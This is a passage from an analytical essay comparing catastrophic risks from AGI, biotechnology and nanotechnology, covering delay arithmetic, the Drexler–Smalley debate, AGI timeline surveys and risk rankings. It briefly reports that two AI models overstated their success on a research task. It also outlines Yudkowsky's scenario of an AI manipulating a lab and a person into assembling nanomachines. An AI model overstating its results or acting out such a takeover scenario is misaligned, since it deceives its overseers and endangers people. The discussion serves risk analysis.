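If the risk from other sources, such as pandemics and war, is above about 0.53% a year, even a perfectly safe AGI would not make up for a 20-year delay. People who agree entirely about AI can therefore still disagree about delay because they have different views of those other risks.

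The formula counts only whether humanity survives. Someone who cares mainly about the people alive today would also count ordinary deaths from age and disease, which makes waiting look far more expensive. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works this out. He supposes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that medicine developed by a superintelligence could extend this to about 1,400. An immediate launch with probability x of killing everyone then raises average life expectancy if

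(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient considering dangerous surgery, and he rejects the comparison with Russian roulette that some other writers on AGI have drawn. When he allows for safety improving over time, many of his cases favor launching at once or waiting a few years at most. He leaves future generations out of this analysis, and he notes that someone who includes them could in theory justify very long delays.

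The case for accelerating AI is contested even among people alive today. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström calls it "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and thinks the race toward superintelligence affects his own chances of reaching 65.

### Whether an aligned AGI would end the other risks

McAleese assumes, almost by definition, that an aligned superintelligence would not be a danger itself and would be powerful enough to remove every other danger. But even if it could stop a pandemic or a war, governments might refuse to let it do what that requires.

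MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that not everything depends on alignment. They think AI that can replace human researchers would probably compress a century of technological progress into a decade, and that this progress could include new bioweapons, drone swarms and nanotechnology. Some of these dangers could arrive before an aligned superintelligence exists to help with them. Some remedies, such as agreements to share power, may be possible only if people negotiate them beforehand. Human decisions would not speed up to match. If the last century had run ten times as fast, leaders would have had 31 hours to resolve the Cuban missile crisis.

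In 2002, Bostrom similarly expected superintelligence to greatly accelerate nanotechnology. He thought this would shorten the gap between the weapon and the defense, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse emphasize how little time people would have to react. Which effect is larger depends on the type of defense. AI could greatly speed up its design, but clinical trials, legislation or the distribution of a vaccine to billions of people would be harder to speed up.

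If AGI gives only partial protection, the case for hurrying weakens. Suppose it halves the other risks instead of ending them, and h is 0.3%. After an early AGI, people would still run a yearly risk of 0.15%, so waiting costs less by comparison. Over the same 30 years, the condition becomes

1 − a′ > 0.9 × (0.9985 / 0.997)²⁰

and the delay pays if it brings the risk from AGI below about 7.3%, rather than 4.4%.

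### Whether anyone can choose the order

Synthetic biology already exists, but AGI could still arrive before the most dangerous things synthetic biology might make possible. AGI could also arrive before molecular nanotechnology, which is the order Bostrom preferred. AI has advanced so quickly that this may happen without any policy to promote it.

Bostrom now thinks the date at which AGI becomes possible is hard to change much, because it depends on technical difficulty and on investment by fierce competitors. In some scenarios, he expects company leaders and policymakers to have more control over how long they wait between having an AGI and deploying it widely. He also thinks waiting is most useful at this stage, because researchers could study the actual system and might make very rapid progress for weeks or months. For many of the cases he considers, he therefore recommends moving quickly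 to AGI and then pausing briefly, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This advice assumes that the first developer to reach AGI will be able to pause, which a close rival might make difficult. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

Others think people can slow the whole process. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by slowing research. The group believes people can delay superintelligence but cannot prevent it. The proposal does not show that governments would cooperate, but a slowdown can tolerate more cheating than a ban on something that replicates in the wild. If a few laboratories ignore the slowdown but take five years longer than they otherwise would have, everyone still gains five years. Promoting defenses requires even less agreement, because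 a single country can fund vaccine or AI safety research by itself.

### Whether AI changes the other risks

The formula treats h as a constant independent of AI, but AI systems well short of AGI may make other weapons easier to build, particularly biological ones. Bostrom also mentions swarms of autonomous drones and political upheaval that might lead to a major war. He hopes for medical breakthroughs, but points out that new treatments need long trials and then more time to reach most of the world. If death rates change sharply around the time AGI becomes possible, he thinks they are more likely to rise.

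This could greatly change the result. Suppose h is 0.1% for the first 10 years but 0.5% during the 20-year delay, because these weaker systems are in wide use. The delay would then be worthwhile only if it brought the risk from AGI below about 0.5%. The result also depends heavily on what people delay. Stopping only the final step to AGI would leave the weaker systems available throughout the wait, whereas slowing AI research as a whole might keep h lower but lose some of AI's help with medicine and defense.

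The other dangers can also affect the risk from AGI. McAleese points out that a war between great powers might be very unlikely to end humanity but could still wreck cooperation on AI and encourage reckless competition. In that case a and h would rise together.

### Engineered microbes before superintelligence

Sotos (2021), a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, argues in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* that people with biotechnology may destroy civilization before superintelligence exists. Sotos distinguishes a "central system", which makes decisions, from the "peripheral systems" it acts through, such as weapons, laboratories and words. Stalin was not superintelligent, but he killed a million people in 1937 and 1938 through the Soviet security apparatus. Sotos writes that Stalin could not have done this in Switzerland.

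By the same reasoning, a superintelligence that wanted to cause a plague would need biotechnology, which malicious people can use as well. These people would also have help from what Sotos calls savants, programs that far exceed human ability in only one or a few fields. He argues that extraordinarily capable biology software must exist before superintelligence, because a superintelligence has to excel at biology along with everything else. But it follows only that such software cannot arrive after superintelligence, and the two could arrive together.

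Sotos then imagines N people who could each end civilization, by which he means either extinction or a profound loss of technological capacity. If each has the same independent probability P of doing so in any year, civilization's median remaining lifetime in years is

ln 0.5 / (N × ln(1 − P)) ≈ 0.69 / (N × P)

If 3,000 people each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilization, the median time until civilization ends is 231 years. With 30,000 people, it is 23 years. If a superintelligence is no more likely to end civilization than one of these people, adding it to the 3,000 shortens the median by only 28 days.

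The argument depends mostly on treating a superintelligence as one more molecular biologist. Sotos also considers a superintelligence with a 5% chance per year of ending civilization, equivalent to 50,000 of his biologists. Adding it to the original 3,000 would cut the median from 231 years to about 13. A superintelligence that dangerous would add little to the risk only if far more than 50,000 people could already end civilization.

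Sotos believes that a world with 50,000 such people is nearer and more probable than murderous software. As a rough proxy for the number with the necessary knowledge, he counts about 180,000 people who published at least five articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. On his assumptions, that number gives civilization a median lifespan of 3.8 years. Civilization would have had only about a 14% chance of lasting from the end of 2015 to the end of 2026, so its survival is some evidence that N or P is lower than he assumed.

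His point about a ceiling on risk is more convincing. If people already had a 99% chance of ending civilization within 20 years, a superintelligence could raise that risk by at most one percentage point.

Sotos rejects an urgent effort to build a protective superintelligence as "the pinnacle of hubris", although so much danger from people would ordinarily be a reason to build AGI quickly. His 3,000 biologists correspond to an h of 0.3% in the survival formula, and 30,000 correspond to 3%, at which no 20-year delay could be worthwhile. He does not calculate the effort's chances of success, but he gives reasons to doubt that AI could provide a defense in time. Microbes can spread widely before anyone deploys a countermeasure, and defenders have to prepare for every kind of attack because an attacker needs only one.

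Sotos would rather reduce the number of people who can cause such a disaster and the probability that any of them will. These measures would also leave a hostile AI with fewer weapons to seize. It might still devise new ones, but Sotos notes that even a brilliant plan may need physical supplies that take time to make, which gives people a chance to interfere. Lowering h would also make it less dangerous to wait for a safer AGI, so biological defense is useful even to someone who worries mainly about AI.

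## Feasibility studies and timeline forecasts

The arguments about order assume that people can build all of these technologies and have some idea when they will arrive. Biotechnology is clearly feasible, since laboratories already practice it. In the early 2000s, chemists and engineers argued publicly about whether molecular nanotechnology was feasible, and the outcome affected how seriously people took its dangers. Philosophers have doubted the feasibility of AGI for much longer, but AI results from 2026 now bear directly on their arguments.

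### Drexler's designs and Smalley's objections

Drexler made his technical case in *Nanosystems* (1992), a book that grew out of his doctoral work at MIT. It rests on calculation rather than experiment. He used accepted physics to work out whether gears, bearings and robot arms a few nanometers across would function. Heat is an obvious worry, because at room temperature everything on that scale jitters. An arm of stiffness s at temperature T strays from its resting position by a typical distance of

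σ = √(kT / s)

where k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. With a stiffness of 10 newtons per meter at room temperature, σ is about 0.02 nanometers. Neighboring carbon atoms in diamond are about 0.15 nanometers apart, so such an arm would very rarely miss by a whole atom. Whether a molecule would then react in the desired way is a separate question, and it became the center of the dispute.

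Drexler's main opponent was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, a family of carbon molecules. In the 2001 Scientific American article *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, Smalley asked how soon Drexler's nanometer-scale robots would appear and answered "never". He calculated that a single machine placing a billion atoms a second would need 19 million years to make about 30 grams of material. Making useful amounts would therefore require enormous numbers of machines, presumably ones that copied themselves.

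He then argued that the machines could not work anyway. A chemical reaction depends on the positions of all the atoms around the site, so a robot would need a finger to control each of them. Fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger might not come off. A researcher had already mentioned "fat fingers and sticky fingers" in an interview for the Los Angeles Times article *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*.

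Drexler and Smalley exchanged four letters in the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News*. The journalist Rudy Baum (2003) introduced the letters in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. His machines would hold whole reactive molecules and bring them together, and bonds between neighboring atoms would keep the atoms inside each molecule in place. Enzymes and ribosomes (the parts of a cell that make proteins) also work without fingers.

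Smalley took up the comparison with enzymes. He wrote that machines using something like enzymes could do precise chemistry, but only in water, so they could never make anything that is unstable in water. He added that biology cannot make a crystal of silicon, or steel, copper or aluminum. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would replace the solvents and random motion of ordinary chemistry, and keeping molecules apart until the right moment would prevent most unwanted reactions. Where a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer would choose other molecules or another target. Smalley thought the reactions that would work reliably this way would make "a very, very short list".

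Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since Smalley was attacking a design that nobody had proposed. Smalley's final objection, about how many reactions work under mechanical control, is much harder to dismiss. Only experiments can settle it, and neither man had the right ones. Chemists had by then used a scanning tunneling microscope, whose fine tip can push single atoms and molecules, to carry out every step of one simple organic reaction. More recently, researchers have used an inverted form of the instrument to add and remove material at chosen molecular sites. Some reactions therefore do work under mechanical control, but these are single operations on a surface, and a factory would need many different ones at enormous speed.

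*Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, a 2004 paper Drexler wrote with Chris Phoenix on doing without self-replicating machines, also bears on Smalley's calculation. Drexler explained in Times Higher Education that systems without such machines would be simpler and more efficient. A factory could still make parts for another factory, as a machine shop can, but it would need supplies and instructions from outside and could not sustain itself on materials from its surroundings. If each factory took a day to build one more, a single factory would become a billion in 30 days. This would avoid the 19 million years in Smalley's calculation without any free-roaming machines. It would not reduce the danger of deliberate misuse, since a government could multiply its weapons factories just as quickly.

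### The official reviews

Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed nanotechnology for the government in 2004. They found no evidence that anyone would develop self-replicating mechanical nanomachines in the foreseeable future, a judgment more about timing than about physics. Their discussion of safety focused mostly on nanoparticles.

The United States Congress asked for a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which components arrange themselves, as water molecules do when they form ice. In the National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), the committee found this feasible for materials and for simple devices such as medical sensors. Complex products are harder because errors accumulate. If each part has a probability e of going wrong, a product with n parts comes out perfect with probability

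(1 − e)ⁿ

If each part has a one-in-a-million chance of error, a product with 1,000 parts is assembled correctly 99.9% of the time, and one with ten million parts about once in 22,000 attempts. Cells and conventional factories cope by sorting and correcting parts during assembly, which simple self-assembly cannot do.

The committee then went beyond its instructions and considered factories like Drexler's. To make large objects cheaply, they would have to combine very low error rates and very high speed with near-perfect energy efficiency. The committee acknowledged technical arguments that this was possible, but found them hard to evaluate because nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas. It concluded that the eventual capabilities of such systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on exploring space with rockets and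 to contemporary studies of space elevators. People have since built the rockets but not the elevators, so the comparison could be favorable or unfavorable.

The council recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations, a verdict that gives no support to Smalley's answer of "never". The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had cofounded to prepare society for such technologies, called the verdict "quite good compared to previous reports out of DC" in *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*.

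### Existence proofs

An existence proof is an example of something that already does what skeptics call impossible. Each of the three technologies has one in nature.

The living cell is the existence proof for molecular nanotechnology. A bacterial ribosome contains about 55 different proteins and builds new proteins from genetic instructions, and the bacterium can copy itself in well under an hour. Heat and quantum uncertainty therefore cannot rule out programmable molecular machines in general. But the cell does not prove that a dry factory could build a computer out of diamond. Biology's limits may be somewhat wider than Smalley implied, since the National Research Council describes enzymes that work at pressures and temperatures outside the normal range for life, and engineered proteins with components that nature does not use. These enzymes and proteins are still far from Drexler's designs.

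Smallpox killed about three in ten people who caught it, and the influenza of 1918 killed tens of millions. These diseases prove that a microbe can cause a global catastrophe, but not that an engineer could make a worse microbe or that any disease could kill everybody. Humanity has survived every natural pathogen so far, but that is only moderately reassuring about engineered ones. Natural selection favors microbes that spread, whether or not they kill, so a designer might combine traits that evolution would not tend to bring together.

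The human brain proves that about a kilogram of matter running on about 20 watts can be generally intelligent. That establishes nearly all of the claim that AGI is possible, in the sense used by Hendrycks, which sets the bar at a well-educated adult. Digital computers may still be the wrong kind of machine, or nobody may work out how to program them. Evolution also searched for hundreds of millions of years, and some of the skeptics surveyed in *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) think that amount of computation would be difficult to replicate. There is no known example of superintelligence, although the limits that the size of the birth canal and the slowness of cells place on brains suggest that better designs are possible.

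Pathogens have the natural example closest to the feared outcome, because smallpox was itself a disaster. Brains show that general intelligence is possible, but not that a machine with it would be dangerous. Cells show only that molecular machines can work in water, which is related to the nanotechnology Drexler proposed but not the same.

### The case that AGI is infeasible

The philosopher Ragnar Fjelland argued in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* (2020) that much human knowledge is tacit. People acquire it by growing up with bodies in a culture and cannot write it down as rules. He wrote that computers are not in the world in this sense. He added that systems trained on large datasets find correlations but do not understand causes, so they cannot work out what would happen if somebody intervened. He accepted that AI could beat people in closed worlds such as the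 board game Go.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, who reject the skeptics' conclusions, describe a related argument by Erik Larson that AGI would need abductive inference (guessing the best explanation from incomplete evidence) and that nobody knows how to program it. Other critics in their survey say there is no obvious path from current systems to general ones.

Results from 2026 have weakened Larson's argument more than Fjelland's. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, and that OpenAI published the computer-checked solution in September. Fjelland could reply that mathematics is another closed world, where a proof checker can verify the results. The solution is harder for Larson to explain, because finding a proof like that involves guessing which ideas are worth trying.

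The claim about causes has held up worst. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended research tasks on AI. The model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate program ran the experiments. On average, it used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each task. An experiment is an intervention, and choosing a good one requires a fair idea of what it will cause.

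Skeptics can point to an October 2026 report by Epoch AI, a research group, that two leading models had failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. One achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%, and both overstated their success. This is good evidence that those models were not AGI on a demanding definition, but it does little to show that no machine ever could be.

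The same distinction applies to a March 2025 survey of 475 AI researchers, cited by Voss (2026) in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*. In the survey, 76% considered it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would achieve AGI, but those respondents may still expect another method to work. Many definitions of AGI now cover only non-physical work. Under those definitions, Fjelland's point about embodiment matters only if such work depends on having a body, and AI systems already do a good deal of it without one.

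### Surveys of AI researchers

Researchers have polled one another about human-level AI for over fifty years. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes several early polls. In about 1972, the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how many years human-level AI would take. About 17% chose 20 years, or the early 1990s, and 25% chose more than 50. At a 2006 conference, 41% of 123 voters said machines would never be able to simulate "every other aspect of human intelligence", and another 41% said it would take more than 50 years.

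Müller and Bostrom ran a survey in 2012 and 2013. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a system able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to name the years by which such a system would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. Of the 549 people they contacted, 170 replied. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

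The overall 50% date depends heavily on who replied. People who had attended conferences on AGI gave 72 of the 170 responses, and their median was 2040, the same as the overall median. The median was 2050 for both the most-cited AI authors and the members of a Greek AI association, and 2048 for participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI. Only 4% of respondents said the chance would never reach 50%, whereas 41% had said "never" in 2006. The respondents in 2006 were a different group, and their question was about reproducing every aspect of human intelligence, which is a harder target than doing most jobs as well as a typical person.

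Katja Grace and colleagues have since surveyed many more researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. They define high-level machine intelligence more strictly, as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median date for a 50% chance of such machines was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, which may explain much of the change.

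Grace and colleagues also asked about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the median for occupations was 2116, 69 years later than the median for tasks. The question was about what machines could do, not whether employers would use them, but Sarma and colleagues treat it as a question about economic deployment as well as capability. If respondents read it the same way, that would explain part of the gap. Respondents may also picture things that software already does when asked about tasks, but a surgeon or a plumber when asked about occupations. Whatever the reason, at least one of the two medians does not reflect a settled belief about when machines will outperform people.

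According to Sarma and colleagues, how the question is asked can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. They also warn against comparing forecasts of different stages. An AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, because a technology's economic effects can take years to appear. Factories took decades to become more productive after they adopted electricity. Software spreads faster than electric motors, so the delay could be much shorter for AI.

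### Forecasts in 2026

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) survey the same people repeatedly, which makes changes of opinion easier to trace. They recruited 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. Members of the public answer the same questions, as do superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts.

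The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's AGI forecasts, made between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters expected it in 2047.

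The date of 2050 is conditional, so it makes AGI look somewhat closer than the experts think it is. Treating the medians as one person's beliefs, the unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

and the chance does not reach 50% until about 2057.

The panelists were also predicting one another's opinions. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks colleagues will take five years to agree that it has arrived should answer 2045. An earlier LEAP question had also asked panelists to predict which scenario the panel would choose. According to comments under its *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after critics objected to how it had presented those answers.

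Other forecasters expect AGI much sooner. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the average forecast in February 2026 on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033. In 2020 the median had been about 2070. Sarma and colleagues point out that the website's criteria for AGI are easier to meet than many definitions. In a survey described in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the median date for AI better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030, but the respondents were self-selected and probably follow AI closely.

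The most confident predictions late in 2026 came from Google DeepMind, which has a commercial interest in how soon AGI arrives. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports that DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years. He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he has suggested testing whether one trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, a test very few humans would pass. In November another co-founder, Shane Legg, put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Legg uses the term for a system that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Recent excitement cannot explain his choice of date, because in 2011 he had already given 2028 as his 50% date.

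Some forecasts are too vague to check. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, complains that the investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* predicts AGI in 2027 without defining it. The omission is unfortunate because the report grades its own predictions, and it rated two of the previous year's ten as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong.

| When asked | Who answered | What must happen | Central forecast |
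|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 respondents to Müller and Bostrom | Machines do most professions as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| 2022 | AI researchers (Grace) | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2060 |
| 2023 | AI researchers (Grace) | The same | 2047 |
| 2023 | AI researchers (Grace) | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| February 2026 | Metaculus forecasters | A system meets four set conditions | 2033 |
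| April–May 2026 | LEAP experts | Most of the panel agrees that AI beats 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| November 2026 | Shane Legg | "Minimal AGI" | 65% chance before 2028 |

Sarma and colleagues cite research suggesting that forecasters tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they are asked. The LEAP median and Grace's 2023 median are both 24 years ahead, which is some reason to be suspicious of them. The 2022 survey, at 38 years, does not fit the pattern, and neither do the forecasts from Hassabis and Legg, which are well under 15 years.

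### How earlier forecasts turned out

Nobody can yet score forecasts of AGI, but people have scored shorter-term forecasts about AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and things they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Superforecasters had also underestimated AI progress in a 2022 forecasting tournament.

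In 2025, a quarter of the experts on the LEAP panel gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30% or less. AI solved one in 2026. In spring 2026, the panel's median forecast was that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert up to 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the testing organization METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

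These misses are a reason to move the slower forecasts of AGI earlier, though not necessarily by much. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well at predicting AI progress in 2025 as people who expected it later. Two people can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about how much work will remain after AI does well on the tests.

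Forecasts of molecular nanotechnology have erred in the opposite direction. In 1995 *Wired* asked five researchers, including Drexler and Smalley, when somebody would build a molecular assembler. Their answers ranged from 2000 to 2025, but 2025 has passed without one. The National Research Council extrapolated more carefully in 2006, when the narrowest wires in the newest computer chips were 90 nanometers wide. Its committee wrote that if chip makers kept halving that width every five years, industry would be working at atomic scale in about 40 years. On that schedule the narrowest wires would now be about 6 nanometers wide, but those in leading chips are still roughly twice that.

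Synthetic biology has a better record of achievement. In 2002 researchers built a working poliovirus from synthetic DNA, copying a genome about 7,500 letters long. Eight years later, the Venter team built a bacterial genome of more than a million letters. Between these two results, the National Research Council described the field's eventual aim as building cells from the ground up. Venter's team did not do that, because it put its genome into an existing cell. But each of these achievements was useful by itself and gave forecasters something to extrapolate from, whereas an assembler that is 90% finished may produce nothing.

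### Why nanotechnology left the lists

Bostrom ranked the misuse of nanotechnology first in 2002, but the best-known 2023 statement on AI risk did not mention it. Some of the reasons for this decline in concern are documented.

Scientists and companies wanted to separate their own work from Drexler's. Rudy Baum writes that Smalley thought talk of nanotechnology's dangers threatened public support for it. In his last letter, Smalley accused Drexler and his allies of having "scared our children". He had read the 30 best essays on nanotechnology by local students, and nearly half of the students assumed that self-replicating robots were possible. When Congress replaced a planned study of molecular manufacturing with the one on self-assembly, a spokesman for the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, said there had been no interest in "playing with Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions". The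 Foresight Institute quotes the remark in *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*.

Research money went to nanoscale materials and devices. An article in MIT Technology Review describes Smalley's new $33 million center at Rice. The New Atlantis (2004) argued that politicians thought they were funding something closer to Drexler's vision. Drexler had used "nanotechnology" for his own proposal, but by 2003 so many people used the word for other things that he had switched to "molecular manufacturing". Nanotechnology budgets could therefore grow without advancing work on the factories he proposed.

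Gray goo, the most vivid danger, also lost its defenders. Drexler himself complained in 2004 that fear of it had hampered debate about more serious matters, such as competition between states. In the same year, Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* called this fear "probably wide of the mark", while still expecting great benefits from more radical forms of nanotechnology. The remaining danger was an arms race with weapons that nobody knew how to make.

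All this evidence concerns chemists, companies, journalists and politicians, so it is only an inference that scholars of catastrophic risk dropped nanotechnology for the same reasons. The doubts about feasibility and the lack of an assembler would have been good reasons to do so. The rapid progress of AI probably mattered too, because these scholars had limited time and new AI results were appearing every month.

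Scholars also now discuss nanotechnology as something that a superintelligence might invent. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to a commercial laboratory, and persuades someone to mix the vials that arrive by post. The mixture forms a primitive molecular machine, which builds better ones. Torres likewise expects that advanced AI could develop nanotechnology, as do MacAskill and Moorhouse. A forecaster who agrees, and who thinks that people are unlikely to develop it first, will count most of the danger from nanomachines as danger from AI. That forecaster may then leave nanotechnology off a list of risks while fearing it as much as before.

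This would also change how to forecast nanotechnology. Progress by human chemists since 2006 suggests that molecular factories are a long way off, and they may never arrive if Smalley was right about the chemistry. If he was wrong and a superintelligence could do the remaining research quickly, when nanotechnology arrives would depend mostly on when AGI does, which could be anywhere from 2027 to the next century.

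## Expert surveys and published estimates that rank the risks

Bostrom's 2002 ranking gave no probabilities, so readers could not tell how much more dangerous he thought nanotechnology was than AI. Three later works gave numerical risk estimates for AI alongside other technologies: a 2008 conference survey, a 2015 foundation report, and Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. Larger surveys of AI researchers have covered only AI.

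### The 2008 Oxford survey

At the Oxford meeting on global catastrophic risks in July 2008, participants filled in an informal questionnaire. For each of eight causes, they gave their best guess at the chance that it would kill at least a million people, at least a billion people, or everyone before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom published the median answers in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008). The last column of the table shows the median for extinction divided by the median for at least a billion deaths.

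| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction | Extinction ÷ 1 billion dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% | 13% |
| Worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Worst nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 50% |
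| Worst natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 1% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% | 3% |

The median for extinction from any cause was 19%.

The ranking depends on the death toll considered. AI ranked well below engineered pandemics, nuclear war and nanotechnology weapons for a million deaths, but tied for first with nanotechnology weapons for extinction.

Respondents thought nanotechnology weapons were ten times as likely as a nanotechnology accident to end humanity. This agrees with Bostrom's 2002 list, which put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and gray goo sixth. The agreement is weak confirmation, because Bostrom's own institute held the meeting and many participants had probably read his paper.

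Sandberg and Bostrom advise readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and this could have a large effect. If 40 people gave a figure and 20 left the question blank because they thought the risk was zero, the median of all 60 would be at the lower quartile of the published answers. Sandberg and Bostrom do not state how many people responded, so readers cannot calculate the actual effect.

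They also mention the availability heuristic, which leads people to overrate dangers that come easily to mind, and unpacking bias, which leads people to give specific possibilities a higher total probability than the general category that contains them. The totals show no obvious sign of unpacking bias, since the eight extinction medians add up to 17.6%, less than the overall 19%, even though that sum counts nuclear wars twice. Respondents may have been allowing for causes not on the list, and several wrote in their own, including a totalitarian world government.

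### If a billion people died, would everyone?

An event that kills everyone also kills a billion people. Dividing one median by the other therefore gives a rough idea of how likely a disaster that killed a billion people would be to kill the rest as well:

P(extinction | at least a billion deaths) = P(extinction) / P(at least a billion deaths)

Respondents put the risk that AI would kill at least a billion people at 5%, and the risk that it would kill everyone also at 5%, a ratio of 100%. These figures suggest they thought that any AI disaster that killed a billion people would kill everyone. The published results do not include their reasons, but one possible reason is that a superintelligence whose goals left no place for people could go on looking for survivors, whereas an epidemic slows down as it runs out of people to infect, and a war ends when one side gives up or the weapons are gone.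 The pattern was weaker at smaller scales, where the risk that AI would kill at least a billion people was half the risk that it would kill at least a million.

The percentages affect which precautions make sense. If four out of five engineered pandemics that killed a billion people would leave survivors, then food stores, refuges and plans for rebuilding are worth having. None of these would help against an AI that left nobody alive, so anyone who accepts the 100% estimate for AI should concentrate on prevention.

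However, a ratio of medians need not describe what most respondents believed. Suppose three people answer like this:

| Respondent | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction | That person's own ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 0.1% | 5% |
| B | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| C | 50% | 5% | 10% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 10% |

The ratio of the medians is 100%, yet only one of the three sees the risk as all or nothing. Rounding can distort the ratio further. A respondent who thought 7% for a billion deaths and 4% for extinction might write 5% both times, which turns a ratio of 57% into 100%. The gap between AI at 100% and nuclear war at 10% is probably too wide for rounding to explain, but rounding might explain the gap between engineered pandemics at 20% and nuclear war at 10%.

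### The twelve risks of 2015

The Global Challenges Foundation, a Stockholm organization concerned with threats to humanity, published *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015), a list of risks that could have an "infinite impact." The term means the end of all human life, or a collapse of civilization into great suffering from which it never recovers. Pamlin and Armstrong searched the academic literature for threats that might go that far, kept those that people could do something about, and checked the result against the priorities of leading organizations. In January 2014 they discussed the list at two workshops, one with risk researchers in Oxford and one with people from the financial sector in London. After these discussions they added one risk, a collapse of the global economic and social system, and removed none.

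Pamlin and Armstrong excluded tsunamis because their damage is limited, and nearby gamma-ray bursts because nobody could prevent them or reduce the harm. Their final list of twelve risks includes AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, which they class as emerging risks, as well as nuclear war, extreme climate change and asteroids. Their main worry about nanotechnology is that it could let small groups build large arsenals, perhaps even nuclear bombs. They mention gray goo only as something that "some have conjectured".

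For most of the risks, they estimate both the chance of reaching a threshold beyond which civilization might collapse and then fail to recover, and the chance of the infinite impact itself. Both estimates cover 100 years for the four risks below.

| Risk | Reaching the threshold | Infinite impact |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0–10% | 0–10% |
| Synthetic biology | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nanotechnology | 0.8% | 0.01% |
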